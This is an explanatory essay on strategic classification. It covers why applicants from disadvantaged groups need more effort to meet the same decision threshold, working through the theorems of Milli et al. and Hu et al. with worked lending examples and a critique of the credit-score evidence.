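# Disparate effort in strategic classification: why disadvantaged groups must invest more to reach the same positive outcome

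## What is strategic classification, and what counts as effort?

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules applied to people who know something about the rule and change their features in response. Features are the facts about a person that go into the decision, such as an exam mark, a debt ratio or the number of open credit accounts. Banks, universities and employers all use such rules, often with software to score applicants. Applicants adapt by paying down a credit card before applying for a mortgage, retaking an exam, or rewriting a CV around the words that a screening program picks out. The field combines machine learning, which produces the rules, with game theory, the mathematics of choices by people who anticipate each other's choices.

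Most of the research is about how an institution can keep its rule accurate once people react to it. In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, a survey of the field, Podimata (2025) credits two independent papers with opening up the question of how much the rule burdens applicants and whether it burdens some groups more than others. The papers are *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* by Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) and *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* by Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), and both start from the same simple game.

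### The basic game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced that game with a story about books. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could in theory predict success by counting the books at home. Once parents knew this, they could fill an attic with unread books before the admissions round, and the count would stop predicting anything. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

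In the notation of Milli and colleagues, the game runs as follows.

1. The institution publishes a rule $f$, where $f(x) = 1$ means that a person with features $x$ gets a positive decision and $f(x) = 0$ means a rejection.
2. A person with features $x$ sees the rule and moves to new features $x'$, at a cost $c(x, x')$. Staying put costs nothing.
3. The institution applies the rule to $x'$, and the person ends up with $f(x') - c(x, x')$.

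In this literature, "effort" means the cost $c(x, x')$, which can stand for money, time or work. A person's best response is the move that maximizes benefit minus effort. Because the institution commits to its rule first, anticipating people's best responses, game theorists class this as a Stackelberg game, one with a leader and a follower.

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100 and lends to those who reach a threshold, or bar, of 60. Each extra point costs an applicant 0.05, and the loan is worth 1. A woman who starts at 45 needs 15 points, which cost her 0.75, so she raises her score and comes out 0.25 ahead. She stops at exactly 60 because further points would cost more and bring nothing. If she had started at 35, reaching 60 would have cost 1.25, more than the loan is worth, and she would have done better to stay where she was. In general, a person raises their score only if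 reaching the bar costs at most 1, so the break-even starting score here is 40.

Hu and colleagues point out that setting the value of a positive decision to 1 only rescales the other quantities. An effort of 0.75 therefore means three quarters of what the loan is worth to that applicant. Hardt and colleagues label the two decisions −1 and +1, which makes both the gain from switching and the limit on worthwhile effort 2. The papers also break ties differently, though this doesn't affect anything below. When the effort required exactly equals the gain, Milli and colleagues assume the person moves, while Hardt and colleagues assume the person stays.

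If a score of 60 separates people who will repay from people who won't, and climbing doesn't change anyone's ability to repay, then a lender that sets the bar at 60 will give loans to everyone who starts at 40 or above, including many who will default. Nobody will climb more than 20 points, though, so the lender can restore its accuracy by moving the bar to 80. Applicants who start at 60 or above can still reach it at a cost of at most 1, and those who start lower give up. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for rules that add up weighted features. Raising the bar by the largest climb that anyone would find worthwhile makes the rule sort people exactly as the old one would have if nobody had reacted.

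This doesn't hurt the lender, but it does hurt an applicant who starts at 65. She must now spend 0.75 in effort to get a loan that she deserved all along and would once have received without any effort. Milli and colleagues based their measure of "social burden" on this kind of effort.

Real rules use several features, and each takes a different kind of effort to improve. Shrivastava and colleagues give hours of test preparation, tuition for a certificate and the effort of building up work experience as examples. If the score is a weighted sum of the features and each unit of a feature takes a fixed amount of effort, the best response is to put all the effort into the feature that raises the score most per unit of effort. Suppose a new credit account adds 4 points for an effort of 0.1, and a year of on-time payments adds 10 points for an effort of 0.5. New accounts add 40 points per unit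 of effort and on-time payments add 20, so a rational applicant opens accounts, which may not benefit the lender.

### Gaming and improvement

Opening accounts changes a borrower's record without making her a better borrower, while paying on time may well make her a better one. Researchers call the first kind of change gaming, because it alters the features without altering the quality they stand for. They call a change improvement only if it alters both.

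The model of Hardt and colleagues treats every response to a scoring rule as gaming. It scores the institution on whether its decision matches the person's original features, so by construction nothing she does afterwards can make her more deserving. This assumption suited their question, which was whether a public rule could stay accurate despite manipulation, a danger institutions often cite to defend keeping their rules secret. They show that it can for a broad class of costs they call separable. Roughly, this means that each set of features has a cost that doesn't depend on how a person got there, so going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. For these costs, they give an efficient algorithm whose accuracy comes arbitrarily close to the best that any rule could achieve against people who best-respond. The assumption is hard to fault for their test data, spam reviews on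 the Brazilian social network Apontador, because a spammer who rewords a message is still a spammer. It is plainly wrong for a student who responds to an entrance exam by learning the syllabus.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked which rules lead people to put their effort into something the evaluator values. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, and the evaluator sees only the features that result.

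The main example is a class with a test and homework. A student can study, which helps with both, cheat on the test, or copy the homework from the internet. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of study adds 2 to each. If the whole grade depends on the test, the student cheats, and if it depends on the homework, the student copies, because each adds more points per hour than studying. If the teacher weights the two equally, the student studies, because an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. But no choice of weights would lead the student to study if an hour of study added just 1 point to each piece of work, because the student could get the same points with less than an hour of cheating and copying combined.

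Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. They also show that if any rule that rewards higher features can produce a given division of effort, a weighted sum of the features can too. The result relies on the strong assumption that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort turns into features. The student also always uses the whole effort budget, so the model describes how effort is divided but not who has to exert more of it.

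Telling gaming from improvement requires knowledge of cause and effect. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) use the example of a software company that favours applicants with open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more to get the job are improving. If good engineers just tend to contribute, the same applicants are gaming. The company's historical data may look identical in both cases. The paper proves that designing rules that reliably produce improvement is at least as hard as working out the causal structure behind the features. It also notes that "gaming" and "improvement" imply moral judgments, and that "good" and "bad" here usually mean good and bad for whoever runs the system. Institutions may not want to encourage every kind of real improvement. In *Incentivizing Desirable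 Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) compare a patient who lowers her cholesterol through diet with one who takes medication. Both reduce their risk of heart disease, but a doctor may prefer the diet.

Recent models allow for both gaming and improvement. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) gives a person two actions that raise the observed feature equally, and makes gaming the easier one. A purely self-interested person facing only one test would therefore always game, so the paper studies sequences of tests. Shrivastava and colleagues instead use one action. They assume that the link between features and qualification stays the same after people change their features, so someone who raises their score to 70 becomes as likely to repay as people who started at 70. Taken literally, this would mean that filling an attic with books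 makes a person educated, so they recommend the assumption for features that record skills or substantive credentials.

Where it does hold, it affects how much effort applicants must make. With a single feature, Shrivastava and colleagues show that the most accurate bar lies somewhere between the bars for a population that never reacts and one that only games. For the invented lender, that means between 60 and 80. An institution that treats every change as gaming will therefore tend to set a higher bar, and require more effort from deserving applicants, than one that allows for improvement.

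Effort is counted the same way whether a student games the exam or learns the material. An evening spent on exam tricks counts as much as an evening spent on algebra, although only the student who studied algebra still benefits if the university rejects her.

### Two sources of disadvantage

So far, every applicant has had the same cost of 0.05 per point. Podimata notes that researchers have mainly introduced differences between groups by varying their starting features or their ability to adapt. From here on, a disadvantaged group is one with lower starting features, a higher cost per step, or both.

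Credit scores show how one group can start with lower features than another. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 scores from a 2007 Federal Reserve report and looked only at borrowers who went on to repay. Among these, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a larger share of them had to raise their scores before a lender would approve them. A gap like this can arise without any difference in ability. Milli and colleagues imagine an employer that treats grammatical errors in job applications as a sign of carelessness. A careful applicant writing in a second language will make some errors anyway and look less qualified than she is.

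Test preparation is the standard example of a higher cost per step. Hu and colleagues describe how American universities that rely on the SAT, a standardised admissions test, encourage students who can afford it to take courses and resit the exam. Two students with the same first score can face very different costs to gain another 50 points. Similarly, where lenders reward existing lines of credit, some people can easily open more and others can't.

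Effort includes more than the money a person spends. Hu and colleagues show that their model also covers people who pay the same fee but are burdened by it more, so a $1,000 course can count as a greater burden for a poorer family. Milli and colleagues also include poor access to information, citing the many high-achieving students from low-income homes who never apply to selective colleges that would often cost them less after financial aid.

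The two sources can produce the same total effort. With the lender's bar back at 60, an applicant who starts at 42, three points below the woman at 45, and needs the usual 0.05 units of effort per point must spend 0.90 in total. So must an applicant who starts at 45 but needs 0.06 per point. Someone who sees only the 0.90 can't tell which problem the applicant has, and the two problems need different help. A better school, for example, could raise the starting score, while a free preparation course could reduce the effort needed per point.

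### Required effort and exerted effort

An applicant with both disadvantages, who starts at 42 and needs 0.06 units of effort per point, would need 1.08 units to qualify. That is more than the loan is worth, so she doesn't try.

| Starting score | Cost per point | Required effort | Exerted effort | Decision at a bar of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | Loan |
| 45 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Loan |
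| 42 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Loan |
| 45 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Loan |
| 42 | 0.06 | 1.08 | 0 | Rejection |

Required effort is the least effort that would get a person a positive classification, whether or not she makes that effort. Formally, it is the minimum of $c(x, x')$ over all $x'$ with $f(x') = 1$, which Milli and colleagues call the individual burden. Exerted effort is the effort she actually makes. For someone who best-responds, the two are equal if required effort is at most 1, and exerted effort is zero if required effort is higher.

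The claim that disadvantaged groups must invest more to reach the same outcome is about required effort, the effort they would have to make to get a positive decision. They may or may not actually make more effort, and the table shows how much required and actual effort can differ. A researcher who measured only the actual effort of these five people would record zero both for the applicant who needed the most effort and for the applicant who already qualified. A group in which many people give up could easily show lower average effort than a group that can reach the same threshold with little effort.

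Milli and colleagues preferred to measure required effort because it assumes less about behaviour. Calculating it takes only the rule and the costs, and the result holds however people respond. Exerted effort depends on what people know and how well they choose. Podimata considers the usual assumption that applicants know the whole rule far from the truth, and reviews work on people who misjudge how the rule weighs their features and so put in too much or too little effort. For example, an applicant who wrongly believes the threshold is 65 may exert more effort than the rule requires.

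Required effort also has a weakness as a measure, because it depends on a cost function, $c(x, x')$, that credit files don't record. Milli and colleagues used real credit scores and repayment data, but they assumed the cost of raising a score by one point and then varied it. Podimata's survey finds that the field as a whole is still looking for a concrete domain in which to apply its theory. The models can therefore establish with more confidence which group faces the larger requirement under stated conditions than how large the difference is in hours or dollars.

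## Why does the same bar demand more effort from one group?

The same bar can require more effort from one group than from another. Milli and colleagues prove this for a group whose qualified members start lower, and separately for a group that needs more effort for each step up. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the gap grows as the bar rises. Institutions have a reason to raise the bar when applicants game it, so an institution that protects its accuracy will tend to widen the gap as a side effect.

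### Putting everyone on one scale

Applicants differ in many features at once, so the model first reduces each person to one number. The outcome likelihood of someone with features $x$ is

$$\ell(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x),$$

where $Y = 1$ means that the person is qualified. For a lender, this is the share of people with a given credit record who go on to repay. A likelihood of 0.3 doesn't make someone unqualified. Three in ten people with that record will repay, and those three are qualified people whom the record makes look risky.

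The model then ties effort to likelihood through what Milli and colleagues call an outcome monotonic cost. Moving to features with an equal or lower likelihood has zero cost, on the grounds that going bankrupt is easier than paying back loans. Moving to a higher likelihood takes effort, and more of it the lower a person starts and the higher they go. Two sets of features with the same likelihood are therefore interchangeable, so the cost can be written as a function $c_L(l, l')$ of the starting and final likelihoods.

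This is a strong assumption, because it requires any two routes to the same likelihood to take the same effort. It excludes the borrower who could raise her score easily with new accounts or with more effort through on-time payments. But it also makes every decision rule equivalent to a bar. Suppose a complicated rule accepts some people with a likelihood of 0.55 but rejects others with 0.7. The rejected people can take on the features of the accepted ones, because moving to a lower likelihood takes no effort. Everyone below 0.55 will also aim for 0.55, because going further would take more effort. The rule therefore works like a bar at 0.55, and the theorems need to deal only with a bar $\tau$ on the likelihood scale.

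Social burden is the average required effort of qualified people:

$$B(\tau) = E\left[c_L(\ell(X), \tau) \mid Y = 1\right],$$

with zero counted for anyone already above the bar. An earlier draft by Milli and colleagues explains that this average combines two kinds of harm: the price paid by people who climb and the obstacle that keeps out those who don't. The measure leaves out unqualified people because a loan that someone can't repay may hurt them, so making it easier to get isn't clearly a benefit. Researchers still use the measure. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) applies it to recourse, the changes by which a rejected person can obtain a positive decision later.

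### Why accuracy pushes the bar up

If nobody reacted to the rule, the most accurate bar would be 0.5, which accepts everyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. Milli and colleagues also treat every response as gaming, so once people react, the institution has the same reason to raise the bar as the lender who moved its bar from 60 to 80.

Each increase in the bar excludes the people who started lowest, which makes the decisions more accurate as long as those people started below 0.5. The most accurate bar, $\tau^*$, is therefore the largest $\tau$ for which $c_L(0.5, \tau) \le 1$. Any higher bar would exclude people who are more likely than not to be qualified.

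Theorem 3.1 shows that as the bar goes up, accuracy rises to a peak at $\tau^* \ge 0.5$ and doesn't rise again, while social burden never falls. It also shows that two bars with different accuracy must have different burdens, so any bar more accurate than a bar of 0.5 places a higher burden on qualified people. The peak $\tau^*$ is the game's Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader's best choice. It has the highest burden of any bar worth considering, since a higher bar would add to the burden without adding accuracy.

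An institution could set its bar somewhere between 0.5 and $\tau^*$. Milli and colleagues give the example of an agency that uses software to direct aid after a disaster. The qualified people are those in need, and a high bar is cruel because they may find it very hard to change their records. But a low bar lets people who aren't in need take scarce supplies. They also suggest that a university might drop an admissions test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the test barely improves its decisions.

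They also have a more technical argument for a lower bar. A Nash equilibrium is a bar that the institution would not want to change after seeing how people responded to it. In their model, these bars form an interval whose upper end is $\tau^*$, so every other bar in the interval has a lower burden. But *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows in a one-feature model that no such bar exists if some people, however few, never change their features while everyone else best-responds. An institution that kept refitting its rule to the latest data would then swing between a low bar and a high one.

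Jagadeesan and colleagues' larger objection is to the assumption of best response, under which everyone knows the bar and does just enough to reach it. If people behaved this way, credit scores would cluster at lenders' cut-off and be scarce just below it. Lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 in 2003, but the distribution of scores from that year is smooth at that point. On New York's high-school exit exams, the number of students did jump at the pass mark, but only because teachers were adjusting marks, and the jump disappeared after grading reforms. Jagadeesan and colleagues also cite a field experiment in Kenya, in which an app paid people if it guessed that they had high incomes. Even participants who could see the exact formula responded erratically, though they tended to change their behavior in the right direction.

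A lender that expects perfect responses sets its bar too high, which adds to the social burden. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare best response with a broad class of other behaviour, in which people never put in more effort than the decision is worth to them and never do worse when the bar drops. Within that class, and under mild further assumptions, best response leads to the highest optimal bar and so to the highest social burden. The trade-off in Theorem 3.1 still exists, but $\tau^*$ overstates the burden an institution needs to impose if its applicants respond imperfectly.

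Theorem 3.1 compares different bars on one fixed scale, the true likelihood, so it doesn't imply that better prediction hurts applicants. Models learned from data differ in how well they rank people, and a model that ranks them better can leave fewer qualified people below the bar. In experiments on real data, *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) found that social burden tended to be highest for models of middling accuracy and was consistently lower for the most accurate ones. Models with similar accuracy could also have very different burdens. An institution with a mediocre model may therefore be able to improve accuracy and reduce the burden together, which it can't do by moving the bar alone.

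### When one group starts lower

Theorem 4.1 deals with two groups that face the same costs but differ in their features. Let $F_a(l)$ be the share of qualified people in the advantaged group whose likelihood is $l$ or less, and $F_d(l)$ the same share in the disadvantaged group. Milli and colleagues call the second group disadvantaged in features if $F_d(l) > F_a(l)$ for every $l$ between 0 and 1. Wherever the institution puts the bar, a larger share of that group's qualified people will be below it. Economists call this strict first-order stochastic dominance. It is a stronger requirement than a lower average, because the two curves cannot cross.

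A group can face this disadvantage even when the institution reads the data correctly. Suppose a smaller share of one group repays its loans, and the lender uses postcodes, which partly reveal who belongs to that group. A woman in the group who always pays on time then gets a lower estimated likelihood of repaying because some of her neighbours don't repay.

The social gap $G(\tau)$ is the disadvantaged group's burden minus the advantaged group's. The proof that it is positive and grows takes four steps.

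1. Write each group's burden as a sum over starting points: $B_g(\tau) = \int_0^\tau c_L(l, \tau)\, dF_g(l)$, where $g$ is either group.
2. Let $s(l, \tau) = -\partial c_L(l, \tau)/\partial l$. This is the effort a person saves by starting slightly higher, and it is positive below the bar. Integration by parts gives $B_g(\tau) = \int_0^\tau s(l, \tau)\, F_g(l)\, dl$.
3. Subtract one burden from the other:

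$$G(\tau) = \int_0^\tau s(l, \tau)\,\left[F_d(l) - F_a(l)\right] dl.$$

Both factors are positive, so the gap is positive.

4. Raise the bar. The integral now covers a longer stretch, which adds to the gap. If $s(l, \tau)$ doesn't shrink at any starting point as $\tau$ rises, nothing offsets the addition, and the gap grows.

The "if" in the last step is the theorem's condition on the cost function, which is that $\partial c_L(l, \tau)/\partial l$ must be non-increasing in $\tau$. This means a head start must save at least as much effort when the bar is high as when it is low. A constant cost per unit of likelihood satisfies the condition, as does any smooth cost that depends only on the distance between $l$ and $\tau$ and rises ever more steeply with it. Corollary 4.1 combines the two theorems to show that an institution that raises its accuracy above what a bar at 0.5 would give also widens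 the gap. The printed corollary has "non-decreasing" in its condition on the derivative, but this must be a slip, since its proof relies on Theorem 4.1, which requires "non-increasing".

An invented example makes the sizes easier to see. Let effort equal the distance to the bar. Among qualified people, let likelihoods be spread evenly from 0.4 to 1 in the advantaged group and from 0.2 to 1 in the disadvantaged group. For a bar $t$ between 0.4 and 1, the burdens are

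$$B_a(t) = \frac{(t - 0.4)^2}{1.2}, \qquad B_d(t) = \frac{(t - 0.2)^2}{1.6}.$$

| Bar | Advantaged group's burden | Disadvantaged group's burden | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 6.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.075 | 0.156 | 0.081 | 2.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 1.3 |

(Nobody in either group starts below 0.2, so the strict condition fails there. The gap is zero for bars up to 0.2 and grows from there to 1.)

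As the bar rises, the difference in effort between the groups grows, as the theorem guarantees, but the ratio falls. With a bar at 0.5, only 17% of the advantaged group's qualified people need any effort to reach it, against 38% in the other group, and those who do have on average a third as far to go as their counterparts. With a bar at 0.7, half of the advantaged group needs to make an effort too. Reporting that the disadvantaged group bears "almost seven times the burden" at the lower bar and "twice the burden" at the higher one would seem to describe progress, even though the average qualified person in that group is now further behind in absolute effort. The theorem covers only the difference, so the choice between difference and ratio depends on the measure's purpose. If effort means money or hours that people could have used elsewhere, I think the difference is the better guide.

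The condition on the cost function also matters. Suppose that effort in the same example equals the square root of the distance, so that each additional step takes less effort than the one before. A head start then saves less effort when the bar is farther away, and the condition fails. The gap is still positive, because the third step of the proof doesn't use the condition, but it shrinks from 0.112 at a bar of 0.7 to 0.080 at a bar of 1. Costs like this are plausible wherever most of the effort goes into getting started, e.g. finding out how the system works or opening a first account. So the claim that the gap exists is more robust than the claim that it widens as the bar rises.

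Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, extend the more robust claim by showing that a single bar requires more effort on average from the lower-starting group within any subpopulation where the same ordering of starting points holds. The subpopulation could be everyone, qualified or not, or only the low-risk defendants whom a court's software has rated high-risk.

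The result also depends on measuring required effort. Milli and colleagues consider an alternative, social utility, which is the average of benefit minus effort among qualified people who best-respond. The disadvantaged group still does no better than the other by this measure, but the gap need not grow with the bar. In the invented example, suppose the effort of climbing 0.2 exactly equals the value of the decision, which makes 0.7 the most accurate bar. Moving the bar there from 0.5 reduces the gap in social utility from 0.21 to 0.17. The gap shrinks because someone who gives up loses the full value of the decision but nothing more, so raising the bar further can't make her worse off, while it still hurts people in the advantaged group who are climbing. Social burden, by contrast, keeps increasing as the bar moves further above her.

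### When one group pays more per step

Theorem 4.2 reverses the setup. Qualified people in the two groups now have identical features, but every change costs the disadvantaged group $\kappa$ times as much, where $\kappa > 1$. The proof takes one line. Each person's required effort is $\kappa$ times that of their counterpart in the other group, so the average is too, and

$$G(\tau) = \kappa B_a(\tau) - B_a(\tau) = (\kappa - 1)\, B_a(\tau).$$

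Here the disadvantaged group's burden is $\kappa$ times the advantaged group's at any bar. The advantaged group's burden never falls as the bar rises, so the gap between the two never shrinks. If the advantaged group is the one from the invented example, and the other group has the same starting points but a 20% higher cost, the gap is 0.0017 at a bar of 0.5 and 0.015 at a bar of 0.7. That is about nine times as large, although the ratio of the burdens is exactly 1.2 in both cases. The gap is zero only if the bar is so low that every qualified person already meets it.

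Unlike Theorem 4.1, this result has no condition on the shape of the cost. But it requires the same multiplier for every person and every change, which is a crude picture of real disadvantage. In one example that Milli and colleagues use, a social media company looks for "influencers", and wealthy users buy followers while others have to attract them one at a time. The multiplier there would surely depend on how many followers a person needs. In another example, universities stop the tenure clock for a year after a birth, for mothers and fathers alike. These policies widened the gap between the shares of men and women who received tenure, and the suggested reason is that fathers' time was less taken up, so they got more research done during the year.

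The theorem concerns the effort that qualified people need. Unequal costs also change which mistakes the institution makes about each group, a separate question that Hu and colleagues study.

Many groups will have both disadvantages. Milli and colleagues say that their theorems don't strictly cover this case and illustrate it with data instead, but the algebra is simple. Let $B_d$ be the burden that the disadvantaged group would have at the other group's prices. Then

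$$G(\tau) = \left[B_d(\tau) - B_a(\tau)\right] + (\kappa - 1)\, B_d(\tau).$$

The first term is the gap from starting lower, and the second is the gap from needing more effort for the same improvement. Both grow with the bar under the condition of Theorem 4.1. The second term is larger when the disadvantaged group also starts lower, because the group then has to improve more to reach the bar. In the invented example with a bar at 0.7, needing 20% more effort for the same improvement adds 0.015 to the gap if the groups start level and 0.031 if the disadvantaged group starts lower. In the second case the total gap is 0.112, compared with 0.081 from the lower starting point alone. A programme that helped disadvantaged people start higher would therefore reduce both terms.

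### The credit-score study

Milli and colleagues used the 2003 credit scores mentioned earlier to test whether real data satisfy these assumptions. Researchers call them FICO scores, after the best-known brand, but they are TransRisk scores, which the credit bureau TransUnion produced with its own model. The data come from the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Milli and colleagues give the number of scores as 301,536, but that is the number of people whose credit records the Board sampled, and about a fifth of them had no score.

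A person counts as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the following 18 to 24 months. Everyone else counts as having repaid, and the study treats them as qualified. Hardt, Price and Srebro prepared the data for fairness research in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which gives the usual cut-off for prime-rate loans as 620 on a scale from 300 to 850. Milli and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100, with the cut-off at 58.

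Among borrowers who repaid, the share scoring at or below any given score was at least as large for Black borrowers as for white borrowers. Apart from possible ties, this is the ordering that Theorem 4.1 requires. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (2021) finds the same ordering in the records of 133,165 white and 18,274 Black people from this dataset. The likelihood of repayment also rises steadily with the score, so a bar on the score works like a bar on that likelihood.

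Milli and colleagues then assumed that each extra point costs a fixed amount $\alpha$ and computed the social gap for every bar from 0 to 100. The gap widened as the bar rose for every value of $\alpha$ they tried, and it widened faster when $\alpha$ was larger. When they also made each point more expensive for Black borrowers, it widened faster still. Keswani and Celis ran a similar check with a linear cost and found no single bar, from 1 to 100, at which the gap favoured Black borrowers. (Separate bars for the two groups can reverse it.)

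Only the ordering of the scores is an empirical finding. The rest follows from the assumed cost. With a fixed cost per point, the gap equals $\alpha$ times the area between the two groups' cumulative curves, up to the bar. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the gap at every bar, so trying several values couldn't have produced a different pattern. Nobody measured whether a point costs Black borrowers more, either. Milli and colleagues call their cost model "coarse" and support the higher cost for Black borrowers with the persistent wage gap, arguing that people with higher earnings can pay down debt more easily.

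The scale also makes the size of the gap uncertain. The Federal Reserve Board published the scores as ranks, so 50 is the median and gaining 5 points means overtaking another 5% of the population. The bar of 58 matches a linear conversion of 620 from the 300–850 scale, but a linear conversion doesn't turn a score into a rank. If the data kept the Federal Reserve's ranks, 58 may not be the bar that prime lenders used, and assuming that every point takes the same effort would mean assuming that every person overtaken does too. Relabelling the scores can't change which group starts lower, so the direction of the gap doesn't depend on the scale.

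The definition of default affects the social burden, which is averaged only over people who didn't default. By the Federal Reserve Board's broadest measure, which also counts public records and new debts sent to collection agencies, 65.9% of Black people in the data had a serious payment problem within 18 months. The figure was 21.7% for newly opened accounts alone. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* reports a similar gap at the prime cut-off of 620, where people had an 18% chance of defaulting on some account but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a given new loan. Under the broader measure, a borrower who would have repaid the mortgage but fell behind on a store card counts as unqualified, so her effort isn't included in the social burden. A narrower definition of default would bring many more people into the average, and they would probably have lower scores than those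 already in it.

Black repayers have lower scores, but the Federal Reserve Board found that, at a given score, Black borrowers had payment problems somewhat more often than the score predicted. Both facts can hold at once, as in the example of the woman and her neighbours, so the lower scores of Black repayers don't prove that the score underrates Black borrowers in general. The extra burden falls on those who repay despite what their records suggest, and the theorem applies to them regardless of why their records look worse.

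The scores are more than twenty years old, but newer data also suggest that disadvantaged groups start with lower scores. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) links credit records to census data for the US population and finds large racial differences in scores that emerge by age 25 and persist throughout life. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time*, reporting on the same research, the differences remain after controlling for income, and the first missed payments are typically on bills such as phone and utilities. However, these comparisons cover all borrowers, while Theorem 4.1 requires the ordering of scores between groups to hold among those who repay.

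The closest evidence in the Federal Reserve's data on how much effort it takes to raise a credit score is how far people's scores moved. Over 18 months, 17% of people gained 10 points or more, but only 1.6% gained 30 or more. Most white people's scores rose in every tenth of the score distribution except the top three, while most Black people's scores rose only in the lowest tenth. This could mean that Black borrowers needed more effort to gain each point. It could also mean that they lost jobs or fell ill more often, or that fewer of them were trying to raise their scores, and credit records can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

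## What happens when one group pays more for each step, or knows less about the rule?

Milli and colleagues proved that a group that pays more for each step bears a larger social burden at the same bar. Hu and colleagues show that an institution with a single rule will also reject some qualified people from this group, accept some unqualified people from the other, or both, even if it knows everyone's costs exactly. A group that knows less about the rule has a further disadvantage because its members can't always find the lowest-cost way to raise their scores.

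### Why the mistakes favour the advantaged group

Suppose each person has a single score $x$ between 0 and 1. Let $c_a(x)$ and $c_d(x)$ be the cumulative effort up to score $x$ for the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, so that an advantaged person needs $c_a(y) - c_a(x)$ to climb from $x$ to $y$. The same climb takes a disadvantaged person at least as much effort. Let $q_a$ and $q_d$ be the lowest starting scores at which members of each group are qualified, with $q_d \le q_a$. Hu and colleagues let $q_d$ be lower because SAT scores, for example, differ by race even before anyone pays for test preparation, and they stress that this implies no difference in ability. Like Hardt and colleagues, they treat every climb as gaming.

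The range of sensible bars follows in four steps.

1. The lowest-scoring qualified member of the advantaged group starts at $q_a$ and will spend at most 1. She can reach $\sigma_a$, where $c_a(\sigma_a) = c_a(q_a) + 1$. A bar at $\sigma_a$ therefore sorts the advantaged group perfectly.
2. By the same reasoning, a bar at $\sigma_d$, where $c_d(\sigma_d) = c_d(q_d) + 1$, sorts the disadvantaged group perfectly. It can't be higher than $\sigma_a$, because the lowest-scoring qualified people in this group start no higher and the same effort takes them less far.
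3. A bar below $\sigma_d$ lets in unqualified people from both groups. Raising it to $\sigma_d$ removes some of these mistakes and adds none.
4. A bar above $\sigma_a$ shuts out qualified people from both groups, and lowering it to $\sigma_a$ is likewise an improvement.

This leaves the interval $[\sigma_d, \sigma_a]$. Any bar strictly inside it admits some unqualified members of the advantaged group and excludes some qualified members of the disadvantaged group. At either end, the institution makes only one of these mistakes.

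Suppose the lender from earlier knows that people who start at 60 or above will repay, whatever their group, and that raising a score by one point takes 0.05 units of effort in the advantaged group and 0.06 in the disadvantaged group. The bars that would separate repayers from non-repayers perfectly are 80 for the first group and about 76.7 for the second. With a single bar of 78, an advantaged applicant who starts at 58 needs 1 unit of effort, the most she will make for a loan, so she gets a loan that she won't repay. A disadvantaged applicant who starts at 61 would repay, but she needs 1.02 units, so she gives up. The lender can't correct for this, because a final score of 78 could belong to either kind of applicant. The lender therefore can't match the near-perfect accuracy that Hardt and colleagues achieved for a population in which everyone needs the same effort to make the same change.

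These mistakes arise only if one rule must apply to both groups. Hu and colleagues assume this because institutions can rarely treat applicants differently by group, especially when the group is legally protected. A lender that could set a bar of 80 for the advantaged group and 76.7 for the other would make no mistakes. The effort gap would even reverse slightly, since an applicant who starts at 65 would need 0.75 units of effort in the advantaged group and 0.70 in the other.

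Which group the mistakes hurt also depends on the assumption that $q_d$ is no higher than $q_a$. The Federal Reserve Board's finding that Black borrowers had payment problems somewhat more often than their scores predicted suggests that $q_d$ is higher, at least for that score and that definition of a payment problem. If disadvantaged applicants in the example repaid only from a starting score of 64, their perfect bar would be 80.7, above the advantaged group's 80. A bar between the two would wrongly reject advantaged applicants and wrongly accept disadvantaged ones. Higher costs alone therefore don't determine which group the mistakes hurt, although they do push in the direction that Hu and colleagues describe.

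Where the institution puts its bar within the interval depends on how many people start in each range and how bad it considers each mistake. Proposition 3 settles a simple case, with groups of equal size, evenly spread starting scores, equally bad mistakes, and costs in the advantaged group that are a fixed fraction of those in the other. The shape of the cost curve then decides:

- If each step takes more effort than the last, as when the final marks on an exam are the hardest to gain, the institution chooses $\sigma_a$. One unit of effort buys less climbing near the top, so a high bar reduces the difference in how far the two groups can climb. Every remaining mistake is a rejection of a qualified disadvantaged person.
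- If each step takes less effort than the last, the institution chooses $\sigma_d$, and every mistake is an acceptance of an unqualified advantaged person.
- If every step takes the same effort, all bars in the interval are equally good. For the lender, the two ranges of mistakes always add up to 3.3 points.

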